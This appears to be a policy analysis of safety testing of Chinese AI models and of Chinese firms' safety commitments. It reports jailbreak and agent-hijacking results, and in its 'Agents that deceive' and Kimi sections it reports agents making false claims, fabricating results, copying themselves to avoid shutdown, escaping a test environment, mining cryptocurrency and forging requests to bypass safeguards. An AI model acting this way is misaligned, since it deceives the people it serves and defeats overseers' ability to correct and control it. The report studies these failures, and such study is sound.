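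Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. If they do this to the newer model, nothing stops the harmful requests and the calculated risk rises from 18 to 60. An index that gives full credit for refusals therefore understates the danger of a downloadable Qwen model compared with one that Alibaba runs only on its own servers.

For the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One plausible reason is that developers can train a model on many examples of requests it should refuse and easily check whether it does, but it is harder to list in advance all the ways an agent might deceive its operators. A developer that looked only at refusal rates could think its models were getting safer even if the risk of loss of control had not fallen.

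Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026. In its August update, it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the rise may come from a change in measurement, since it followed the new version.

### Shanghai AI Lab's comparison

For a technical report of July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab ran the same tests on 18 Chinese and Western models and found that none crossed a red line. Most reached the early-warning zone for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models also reached it for self-replication and deception. For most models, the lab could not rule out that they had reached this zone for biological and chemical risks.

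A follow-up, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026), proposes ways to reduce the risks from attackers and from systems that escape control, which makes it more useful to a developer than a rating alone. Alibaba or Tencent could apply the proposals without adopting the laboratory's red lines.

Researchers from the laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also built a harder test of hacking ability, called PACEbench, and tried it on seven frontier models. Some models succeeded on simple tasks with a single vulnerability, but performance fell sharply in networks of several computers, and none got past real defences such as web application firewalls. The researchers concluded in late 2025 that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks, but later models are considerably better at attacking networks.

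### CAISI and UK AISI

CAISI has evaluated a series of leading Chinese models, and it tested Kimi K3 jointly with UK AISI. None of the five evaluations below covers a model from Alibaba or Tencent.

| Date | Chinese models | Main comparison models | Scope | A main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | 19 benchmarks | R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak; US models with 8% |
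| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4, three DeepSeek models | Eight capability benchmarks and a test of political content | Below GPT-5 and Opus 4 on both cyber benchmarks |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Leading US models | A suite of capability benchmarks | About eight months behind |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine capability benchmarks, plus refusals and agent security | Refused none of ten exploit-development tasks |
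| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | The most cyber-capable US models, GLM-5.2 | 41 exploit-development tasks and a simulated network attack | Completed the network attack in one of ten attempts |

DeepSeek's results of 2025 were poor even though R1-0528 was the most secure of its three models. Agents built on it were also 12 times more likely than leading US models to fall for hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that divert an agent from its user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. (NIST, a standards institute, is CAISI's parent body.)

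GLM-5.2 did much better on some of the same points. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it, though attacks developed specifically for each model worked sooner on GLM-5.2 than on the US models. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber questions, with or without a jailbreak. The US agency CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model complied with sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. Zhipu had published no results of its own on safeguards or agent security.

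In its biology tests, CAISI measured whether a model complied and how much detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were accurate. A model that confidently gives useless instructions would score badly, even though it would be less dangerous than one that rarely answers but gets the science right.

Kimi K3's safeguards also did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32% on the exploit tasks, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious outcome, which the best US models achieved in about half the tasks.

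The network attack consisted of 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 step 11, while the best US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which shows that it can sometimes break into a small, weakly defended network on its own once someone gives it access. That result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the result does not contradict PACEbench, where real defences stopped every model.

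UK AISI also published a broader comparison of open-weight and closed models in July 2026, its first on the subject. The analysis, which included GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills and that the gap had shrunk that year, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. A smaller gap gives a bank or a hospital less time between learning what the best closed models can do and facing attackers who have downloaded something similar.

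### How fair the comparison is

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records vulnerabilities in every system the institute tested, so a successful jailbreak does not in itself set a Chinese model apart. But the expert effort needed to break safeguards against certain requests differed fortyfold between two models released six months apart. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. CAISI's 94% result for DeepSeek is serious mainly because testers needed only a common jailbreaking technique.

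CAISI also tested the models under different conditions. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters that Zhipu may use on its commercial service. It tested the safeguards of the American models as the public uses them, including any additional classifiers from their developers. Zhipu's own customers may therefore have better protection than CAISI measured.

The objection has less force for misuse, because an attacker can use the model without its developer's filters, just as CAISI did. A test of the commercial service would be more informative for a company deciding whether to buy access from Zhipu. CAISI acknowledges that such a test might give different results.

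In other respects CAISI took care to treat GLM-5.2 fairly. It used Zhipu's recommended settings and a special mathematics prompt that raised scores by 5–10%, and it reproduced two of Zhipu's published results to check that it had set the model up correctly. When testing capability rather than safeguards, it switched off the American models' additional filters, because refusals could have made those models look less capable than they are.

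### Tests of political content

One of the few outside tests to include Tencent concerns propaganda. In 2025 NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Baidu's Ernie on ten false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media. The five systems repeated the claims or failed to correct them 60% of the time in English and about 67% in Mandarin, according to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*. Yuanbao produced the most state-aligned misinformation in Mandarin. NewsGuard also tested ten Western models, but on only two of these claims, and almost all of the models rejected them.

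CAISI also tests political content, and its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking included one Alibaba model, Qwen3-Next-80B, for comparison. CAISI reported that Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when it was asked in Chinese and 7% in English. A European company that tested such a model only in English could therefore miss much of the problem.

These tests reward nearly the opposite of what the Chinese filing process rewards. NewsGuard marks Yuanbao down if it repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan, but Tencent may have trouble with the internet regulator if Yuanbao contradicts that position. A poor result on such a test is evidence about the information users receive, not about whether Hy4 would help someone make a weapon.

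### Agents that deceive

In September 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 200 research papers and technical documents and interviewed a dozen people, including AI experts. It found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or challenged the limits set for them, according to The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*. Not all of the agents' builders were Chinese, so someone other than the model's developer may have set an agent's instructions and permissions.

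The AZB's *Chinese AI Agents Show Deception and Safety Risks in Tests* describes a study in which agents competed for a fictional customer's contract. They made false claims in 88% of sessions each with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview and Moonshot's Kimi-K2, and in 84% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. When the agents could learn from earlier rounds, deception increased by 12 to 20 percentage points. A rate of 84% or 88% cannot rise by 20 points, so the increase must refer to a different measure or the rates must already include the later rounds. American models in the experiment behaved similarly.

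Researchers in another study gave 11 agents, built on Chinese and American models, tasks with broken tools or missing files. Some agents guessed the answer, invented results or fabricated files instead of reporting failure. These agents had information showing that the task had failed but still presented it as complete, whereas in an ordinary hallucination the system has no sign of its mistake. A company using such an agent for its accounts could discover the failure only by checking the underlying files.

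A third experiment, at Fudan University in March 2025, tested an agent built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. When the agent learned that it might be replaced, it copied itself to another computing environment. It also developed strategies to avoid being shut down. It never reached the wider internet.

Many of these experiments were designed to provoke failure, so their failure rates do not measure how often an agent would misbehave in ordinary use. Two incidents during development are more informative because nobody was trying to produce them. Developers of ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, found that it had connected to an outside machine and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. Their security systems detected and stopped this. DeepSeek disclosed in September 2026 that some agents in its training system had tried to forge user requests and get around safeguards to obtain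 answers. It tightened access controls in response.

Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University thinks the cases show that the ingredients for an uncontrolled escape are present. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, sees the same warning signs as in American laboratories, but in less capable systems. He does not consider the Chinese examples particularly dangerous yet, but expects such misbehaviour to become harder to handle as agents improve.

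Reuters found no evidence that a Chinese agent had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded a shutdown. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment cautions that incidents in China might not become public. DeepSeek's disclosure shows that some do become public, but the company chose what to report.

### The Kimi incidents

According to Insurance Journal (2026), the American firm Frontier Security reported in August 2026 that Kimi K3 had left a test environment the firm had set up with free software from UK AISI.

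Mint reported that Moonshot reviewed its safeguards after researchers obtained answers from Kimi models about carrying out assassinations and producing biological weapons. It did not report a failure rate or say whether an expert had judged the answers workable. The incident is good evidence that Kimi's refusals could fail on very serious subjects, but poor evidence of how often they fail or how much an attacker would gain. Moonshot's review can improve its own service and future models, but not the copies of Kimi K3 already downloaded.

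### What the choice of tests reflects

Cyberattacks are the only severe risk that all the main testers have examined in detail. CAICT, CAISI and UK AISI agree that several Chinese models have weak safeguards against helping with such attacks. CAICT's findings are more persuasive on this point than CAISI's alone would be, because CAICT has no political reason to make Alibaba's models look dangerous.

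CAICT notes that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with the country's laws, policies and values. This focus suits CAICT, whose ministry wants companies to follow the rules and the industry to grow. It also means that CAICT's published results largely omit biological weapons, which Western testers and Shanghai AI Lab treat as a central danger.

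National interest is at least as visible in Washington. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and to assess the state of international competition. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that American AI dominates. The summary covered DeepSeek's performance, cost and adoption as well as its security, although the first three are not safety problems in themselves.

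Such statements are a good reason to read CAISI's summaries with caution, but not to dismiss its measurements. The agency reported that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and that it resisted hijacking better than its open-weight rivals. An agency interested only in discrediting Chinese products would probably not have volunteered either finding. The bias is more likely to be in CAISI's choice of models and questions.

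Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab come closest to a common standard, since both test Chinese and Western models for the same severe risks. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, has chaired TC260's working group on AI safety since March 2026. At the group's first meeting, he proposed exploring ways for countries to recognise one another's evaluation results. Cyber tests would be the easiest to start with. Mutual recognition would be nearly impossible for tests of political content, because China and the West disagree about which answers are correct.

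### Testing without the developer's consent

Open weights make testers much more independent of developers. CAISI did not need Zhipu's or DeepSeek's servers, and another tester can download the same files and repeat the work. A model that runs only on its developer's servers may change between tests, and the developer can close a tester's account.

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint test of Kimi K3 on 23 July, before Moonshot had released the weights. Because of the way the model was hosted, they could run only a small selection of cyber tests, and they based its overall cyber score on a single benchmark. Outside testers will face similar limits with Qwen4-Max, because Alibaba has decided not to release its weights. They can test the model through Alibaba's cloud service, but not on their own machines.

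CAISI warns that its refusal-test figures for GLM-5.2 are a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse, because people who run the open model themselves can remove its refusals. It did not test a version with the refusals removed. An attacker with such a version would have a model about as capable on cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released four months before GLM-5.2.

A model with few refusals also has legitimate uses. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful, according to The Standard. A test that only counts refusals would mark GLM-5.2 down for answering requests that Hugging Face's investigators needed answered.

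## Reasons given for taking part, staying out and shutting out

Neither Alibaba nor Tencent is known to have publicly explained why it attended the Bletchley summit or why it did not sign the Seoul commitments. The explanation that best fits their conduct is that they treat safety mainly as a duty to Chinese regulators, so a foreign pledge would add obligations and bring them little benefit. This is an inference from what their executives have said about AI risk generally and from what other Chinese companies did in a similar position.

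### Statements from Alibaba and Tencent

In mid-2023, a few months before Bletchley, Tencent's founder Pony Ma wrote that AI might greatly improve human well-being but could also inflict "huge pain", though he did not elaborate, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tencent boss Pony Ma wants to develop AI tech*. That May, hundreds of scientists and executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The newspaper said Chinese executives had been less vocal about such dangers as their country tried to catch up.

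Tencent has since become more specific. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, told a conference in Hong Kong in November 2026 that AI models' hacking skills, and soon their biological skills, would reach a level that could well cause harm. He expected biological risks to be harder to control because legitimate research and misuse can look so alike. He said every company that releases open models, Chinese or not, had to take these problems seriously, according to *Giám đốc khoa học của Tencent cảnh báo*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô.

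According to An ninh Thủ đô, Tencent also says that Hy4's biological abilities are well below the company's own high-risk threshold. Tencent therefore seems to have at least one internal threshold, the central element of a Western safety framework. But outsiders cannot tell whether "high risk" means helping a novice follow a known recipe or helping an expert design a new pathogen. In the launch statement quoted by The Standard, Tencent promised "a more responsible approach to model training, open-sourcing, and release" and named cyber and biological risks, but not loss of control.

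Alibaba's leaders have talked mostly about growth and independence. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, told founders and investors in Turin on 7 October 2026 that open source was "the only way to go" for Europe if it wanted to control its own AI (Constantin, 2026, *Joe Tsai*). He compared sharing models to a leading university that welcomes people from around the world and gives out scholarships, and called it a philosophical choice by Chinese companies, according to Báo Mới's *Chủ tịch Tập đoàn Alibaba Thái Sùng Tín* (2026). Five weeks later Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights, so commercial interests evidently limit what it shares.

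Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, predicted in September that machine thinking could one day exceed human thinking a thousandfold, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026). At the same conference, Liu Dayiheng, who leads the work on Qwen's language models, presented plans up to Qwen 5 and highlighted progress in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own, better successors, according to JawaPos' *Alibaba Bangun Ekosistem AI dari Cip hingga Pusat Data untuk Kejar Superinteligensi* (2026). Many Western researchers consider recursive self-improvement the most likely route to a loss of control over AI.

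### Tang Jie's letter and the other founders

Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who started Zhipu, has made the fullest statement on safety by a Chinese founder. On 11 July 2026 he sent his staff a letter announcing a two-year programme called "Touch High", which puts research towards artificial general intelligence ahead of short-term income. Its four parts are long tasks, autonomous agents, models that train themselves, and safety. Tang wrote that he most wanted to emphasise safety.

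In his letter, Tang says he wants to build human ethics, social norms and Chinese law into the model's values rather than add "patches" to a finished model. He also plans to spend on the order of ten billion, presumably yuan (about US$1.4 billion), on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its decisions. That would be roughly six times the annualised revenue of Zhipu's model platform in March 2026. He argues that research on superintelligence and on keeping it aligned with human aims must advance together, and that society will permit such a technology only if it is safe.

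These are serious aims, but in the letter Tang sets no risk threshold, does not say what test result would make Zhipu stop, and does not mention the Seoul commitments, which Zhipu had signed two years earlier. The section on self-training is also in some tension with the one on safety. Tang wants to let a system rewrite its own code inside a secure test environment so that its progress no longer depends on the speed of human engineers, who are also the people who would notice if something went wrong.

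Tang defends open release on grounds of both safety and fairness. He argues that real security comes from broad participation and oversight, not technological barriers, according to Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies*. Public scrutiny can reveal a model's flaws, but the developer cannot recall copies already in use. Zhipu seems to have recognised this problem, since a month later it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. In December 2025 Zhipu indicated that it was developing a plan for existential risk, according to Asia Financial, but the Future of Life Institute still gave the company an F in that domain the following summer.

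Other founders have said much less about safety. The day before Tang's letter, Yan Junjie of MiniMax told his staff that he would take no salary until the company achieved artificial general intelligence. He promised them 4% of the company from his own holding, and a further 1% to support open-source developers. National Business Daily, which compared the two letters, describes Yan's as mainly about the long-term commitment of the founder and his team. MiniMax, too, had signed the Seoul commitments. Neither Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek nor Yang Zhilin of Moonshot is known to have made a comparably detailed statement on safety.

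A founder's silence is weak evidence about a company's practice. DeepSeek disclosed misbehaviour by its own agents in September 2026 and Moonshot limited the hacking skills of a new model in October, and neither needed a founder's manifesto to do so. But when a release date approaches, staff and critics can appeal to a founder's public promise, and DeepSeek's and Moonshot's staff and critics largely lack one.

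### Who writes about frontier risk in China

The firm SemiAnalysis, which counted Chinese developers' safety disclosures, also reviewed 102 texts by Chinese experts and officials. Frontier risk or loss of control appeared in 86% of texts by technical scientists, but only 22% of those by legal scholars and 23% of those by officials.

This division would help to explain why Chinese rules cover content much more than dangerous capabilities. Officials and lawyers write the rules, while the people most concerned about loss of control mostly advise them or work in laboratories. The division also explains how Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao could sign strong warnings abroad for years without the rules imposing any corresponding duty on Alibaba or Tencent.

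With only 102 texts, each group must be fairly small, so the percentages are imprecise. If officials had written 30 of them, for example, 23% would mean seven texts, and even a random sample of 30 would be consistent with a true share of 12% to 41%. The gap between officials and scientists would remain despite an error that large, but the one-point difference between officials and legal scholars is too small to be meaningful.

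The way texts are selected and counted is probably a bigger problem than sampling error. Texts on AI safety are easiest to find among authors who already write about it, and a few prolific scientists could account for much of their group's total. Counting mentions also treats a passing remark the same as a whole article. An official who writes about labels for AI-generated images may worry about loss of control but have little occasion to discuss it.

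Official concern may also be growing. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The Governance Framework 3.0, which includes a long list of deceptive behaviours, followed two weeks later. A sample that pools several years would understate any recent rise in concern.

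### Safety as a compliance duty

A Chinese company that treats safety as a matter of compliance would do what the regulator asks, join pledges organised by government-linked bodies, and publish little else. Alibaba and Tencent behave much like this. Both signed the AIIA commitments and the 2026 agent pacts, and both have submitted to a filing process that Matt Sheehan, speaking to ChinaTalk, calls "a burdensome compliance regime". Employees who spend most of their safety hours on political content have less time for voluntary tests.

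Compliance does not fully explain the companies' choices, since Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI work under the same regulator as Alibaba and Tencent and signed in Seoul or afterwards. Tencent also filtered Hy4's training data, although no rule required it. This suggests that a company will go beyond its duties when it sees a benefit, such as foreign customers for a start-up or a better reputation for a large open release. Alibaba and Tencent were already famous, so they could expect to gain less from signing.

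### Computing power and staff

Chinese researchers often complain of a shortage of computing power. At a summit in Beijing in January 2026, Yao Shunyu said advanced chip production was a main bottleneck, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen, said Chinese companies were "stretched thin just meeting delivery demands". He left Alibaba soon afterwards, the third senior executive to leave, Semafor's *Chinese tech firms struggle to keep pace in AI race* (2026) reports. The shortage has since worsened. In November, Zhipu reportedly postponed releases because new American rules had reduced its access to rented chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

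Yet safety tests need very little computing power compared with training. Generating a token takes about two calculations for each active parameter of the model. Suppose Alibaba ran a hundred long hacking tests on a model with 95 billion active parameters, and each test used 100 million tokens. The total would be

2 × 95 billion × 10 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP

This is about one ten-thousandth of the estimated 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for training a Qwen model of that size. The calculation excludes the extra computation needed to process long texts, but even ten times as much would be negligible. Writing a safety framework takes no computing power.

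A shortage of skilled staff is a better excuse, because a biological test needs experts to write the questions and judge the answers, and a company racing to deliver products may not want to spare them. But a shortage of staff or money should affect the start-ups most, and they publish safety results more often than the giants. All three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments were also start-ups. Alibaba spends about US$25 billion a year of cash from its e-commerce business on AI, according to Tsai in Constantin.

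### Direction from the state

China's government prefers to discuss AI at the United Nations and in bodies that it leads, and large companies have good reason to heed its wishes. The South China Morning Post recounts that Tencent set aside 50 billion yuan for a "common prosperity" fund after Xi Jinping made that a major goal. A company that sensitive to official priorities might well avoid a British and South Korean pledge even if nobody forbade it.

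But a general ban is implausible. Tang founded Zhipu with state backing and describes its purpose partly as serving national strategy. Yet Zhipu signed in Seoul on the first day, while the Chinese government stayed out of the ministerial statement there. No punishment is known to have followed, and two more companies signed nine months later. Alibaba and Tencent could still be more politically cautious, because regulators watch them more closely than a start-up, but neither company is known to have confirmed this.

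China's leaders also support open models. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* describes a speech by Xi as a strong endorsement of openness, alongside cooperation with countries in Asia and along the Belt and Road, China's programme of foreign infrastructure investment. A Chinese company was already helping Kazakhstan build a national AI system. This gives Alibaba and Tencent a role abroad, with customers who may not care whether the companies have signed a Western pledge.

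### Reliance on open weights

By releasing their models openly, Chinese developers gain users they would otherwise struggle to win, especially in countries that distrust both American and Chinese cloud services. The Seoul commitments could threaten this business, because a signatory that found a dangerous capability in a model might have to keep the weights private. By that reasoning, Alibaba, with the most downloaded family of open-weight models in the world, had more to lose from signing than almost any other developer.

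There is only limited evidence for this explanation. Meta and Mistral signed in Seoul when open weights were central to their strategies, and Zhipu signed and later released GLM-5.2 under a very permissive licence, so signing evidently does not prevent open release. Alibaba's decision on Qwen4-Max also shows that it is willing to accept a closed flagship model.

### The objection to Western standards

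According to The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*, people in China's AI industry argued in early 2026 that its companies reduce risks in their own way. They stressed the importance of cultural context and said outsiders should not judge the companies from a Western perspective.

They have a point about some measurements, such as the few indicators in the AI Safety Index that reward agreement with its publisher. Countries also differ on what counts as harmful speech.

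The objection is much weaker for severe risks. A pathogen is as dangerous in Hangzhou as in London, and Chinese institutions use much the same list of dangers. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ mainly in how they frame and rank them, The Standard reports. In Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, a Chinese researcher who trains AI agents said their team took some of its cues on safety from Western organisations such as METR. The people who build the models seem less troubled by Western standards than those who speak for the industry.

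### US trade and military lists

Two American lists complicate cooperation with Chinese developers. Suppliers need a licence to send controlled American goods, software or technology to a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchases, with a ban on new direct contracts from the end of June 2026, but it can also deter investors and partners.

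| Company | US listing up to February 2026 | Part in Western-led forums |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | On a version of the military list that the Pentagon published and quickly withdrew in February 2026 | Attended Bletchley in 2023 |
| Tencent | Military list, January 2025 | Attended Bletchley in 2023 |
| Zhipu | Entity List, January 2025 | Signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 |
| MiniMax, 01.AI | None known | Signed the Seoul commitments in February 2025 |
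| Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek | Entity List, 2019 | None known |

Tencent called its listing a mistake. Zhipu was listed on the grounds that its research advanced China's military modernisation, which it denied. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since put Alibaba back on its list.

Listing cannot explain why Alibaba and Tencent did not sign in Seoul, because neither was on a list in May 2024. Zhipu remained a signatory after it was listed. When the British government updated its web page in February 2025, about three weeks after the Commerce Department's decision, it added two Chinese companies and kept Zhipu. Zhipu also answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026.

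Listing would affect work in a body such as the Frontier Model Forum, where companies can exchange confidential findings, more than attendance at a public summit. Neither list forbids a company to attend a summit, sign a pledge or read published research. But an American developer might need a licence to give Zhipu unpublished details of a cyber test, and the developer's lawyers might advise against meeting at all. Listing also discourages Chinese companies from taking part. Tencent has little reason to open its safety records to foreign institutions while the American military treats it as part of the Chinese military.

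### The case for keeping Chinese companies out

The most practical argument for exclusion is that safety work reveals valuable secrets. Suppose several American developers meet to compare their methods for detecting distillation. If Anthropic is right that Alibaba distilled Claude without permission, inviting Alibaba could help it avoid detection in future. Details of how to remove a model's safeguards, or test whether it can design a pathogen, are sensitive for similar reasons.

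The best reply is to choose the subjects of discussion carefully. Alibaba can discuss what counts as a serious incident, or how to shut down a runaway agent, without knowing how Anthropic detects extraction. ChinaTalk notes that American know-how also reaches China in other ways, including espionage and ideas shared at parties in San Francisco. Keeping Chinese companies out of discussions of risk thresholds would do nothing to stop any of this, though it would still be prudent to keep them out of discussions of security measures.

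Another worry is that Western forums make weak promises look credible. "China is leading the world in AI governance: other countries must engage", a 2025 opinion article in *Nature*, urged governments to join a Chinese-proposed international organisation in Shanghai. Lingua Sinica replied that China's many rules had not stopped simple jailbreaks from working on its best-known models. If a summit had praised DeepSeek's pledges, customers might have trusted the model more than it deserved.

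That danger is real, but a signature can also have the opposite effect. Zhipu promised a safety framework, so critics can fault it for not having one, while they can only say that Alibaba ought to have one. Hosts could reduce the problem by publishing which signatories have missed their deadlines. This would embarrass other countries as well as China, since several of their signatories have missed deadlines too.

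### The case for including them

China and the United States face some of the same dangers from AI, and neither can contain them within its borders. A self-spreading agent could cross a border within minutes, wherever its developer is based. China's security minister has called American models a threat to Chinese infrastructure, and American officials say much the same about Chinese models, so each side already accepts that the other's failures could hurt it.

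Sceptics reply that a shared danger does not make promises reliable. According to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, head of technology research at the consultancy Trivium, thinks a major security incident could lead Beijing to restrict open-weight releases. But, citing COVID-19 as a precedent, she expects Beijing would close itself off and not share what had happened. If she is right, contacts with companies would fail when they were most needed. This is a reason to agree on reporting duties in advance, as Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, has proposed.

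Chinese models are also used worldwide. About 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face now build on a Chinese base model, according to the Trivium China Podcast. Many of these derivatives have few users, but the share is large enough that a safety standard without Alibaba would miss much of what developers modify and run.

Governments can achieve some of this without cooperation, by testing open models and regulating the companies that use them. But testing after release is too late to stop a dangerous model from spreading, and only the developer can describe its training data, its failed tests and the incidents it contained before anyone noticed. The information companies could share is therefore probably the best argument for including them, provided they share it. DeepSeek's disclosure about its own agents would have been more useful at a technical meeting where others could ask questions.

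### GLM-5.2 and the Hugging Face break-in

Supporters of open weights gained a striking example when Hugging Face, an American platform, used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to investigate the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, as The Standard reports. An investigator has to ask what a piece of attack code does and how the intruder might proceed, and strict safeguards can misclassify these questions as an attacker's.

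The example supports the claim that defenders need models that will discuss attacks. Those models need not have open weights, because a closed developer could offer a less restricted version to security teams it has vetted. The low refusal rate that helped Hugging Face also counted against the model in CAISI's tests.

The other claim is about control, and open weights do make a difference there. A company that holds the weights can run the model on its own machines without sending evidence of the attack to anybody else, and nobody else can switch the model off in the middle of an investigation. Foreign users had reason to worry about losing access in 2026. According to Business Standard, Anthropic briefly restricted some of its frontier models after the US government asked it to suspend their use by foreign nationals. A bank in Singapore might reasonably want a model that the US government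 could not have withdrawn.

One successful investigation cannot settle whether open models help defenders more than attackers, since the next attacker can use the same model on the same terms. Defenders have to find every weakness that matters because an attacker needs only one, but they can search their own code first and repair what they find. Hugging Face's experience is good evidence only that very strict refusals have drawbacks.

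### Amodei's proposal and the answer from Beijing

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he asked AI companies to slow down so that precautions could keep up. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes three steps: independent safety reviewers inside companies, coordinated standards within democratic countries, and eventually agreements with the rest of the world. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him.

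China would join this plan only at the third step, and until then its progress would determine how far the Americans could slow down. Amodei warned that if the Americans gave up more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. He therefore wanted to keep democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible", according to Qian in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. The plan includes limits on chip exports for the same reason.

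The state newspaper China Daily called the proposal a coordinated response to Chinese competition, meant to "blunt China's AI advance", win favourable policies in Washington and keep investors interested. It compared the proposal to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and wrote that a global framework without China "is not quite global", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. According to the Trivium China Podcast, Beijing also issued a diplomatic statement rejecting a coordinated slowdown, and the Global Times, another state newspaper, questioned Amodei's motives.

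China Daily was right that the plan would hold China back, since Amodei says so himself. Its account of his motives is harder to accept, because a company that cared only about competition would be unlikely to invite outside reviewers into its offices. Altman also later said that slowing internal development had been a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic could still be both worried about the technology and pleased to see its Chinese rivals lose access to chips.

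The dismissive tone in Beijing did not mean that Chinese officials denied the risks. China Daily itself called for cooperation where neither country could manage the consequences alone. Schaefer thinks China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. China objects to the terms of the bargain, under which it would remain behind while those ahead decide how fast to go. The Trump administration also rejected the idea, arguing that China would not slow down.

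Senior Chinese experts returned to the subject at a forum in Hong Kong in December. Gao Wen, who directs a laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back progress over a single worry. Gong Ke wanted evidence and the market to set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests, and cited civil aviation as an industry that combines strict safety rules with innovation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. None of the three speaks for Alibaba or Tencent, and neither company is known to have answered Amodei. Ten days after the essay appeared, Wu gave his speech on machines that outthink people.

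### What Chinese developers would do if Americans slowed down

ChinaTalk argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would probably slow down too, whether they wanted to or not, because they depend on American progress for much of their own and would have less to copy. Most people assume instead that China would carry on at its present speed and take the lead.

ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing down. In the first, American companies use less computing power or restrict the use of AI in AI research. The Institute for Progress estimates that giving up half of their computing power would shorten a seven-month lead by about three and a quarter months, and giving up three-quarters would shorten it by six and a half. The true loss might be smaller, because developers have less to learn from the leader as they catch up. ChinaTalk concludes that such restrictions would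 take away a good part of the American lead, but probably not all of it.

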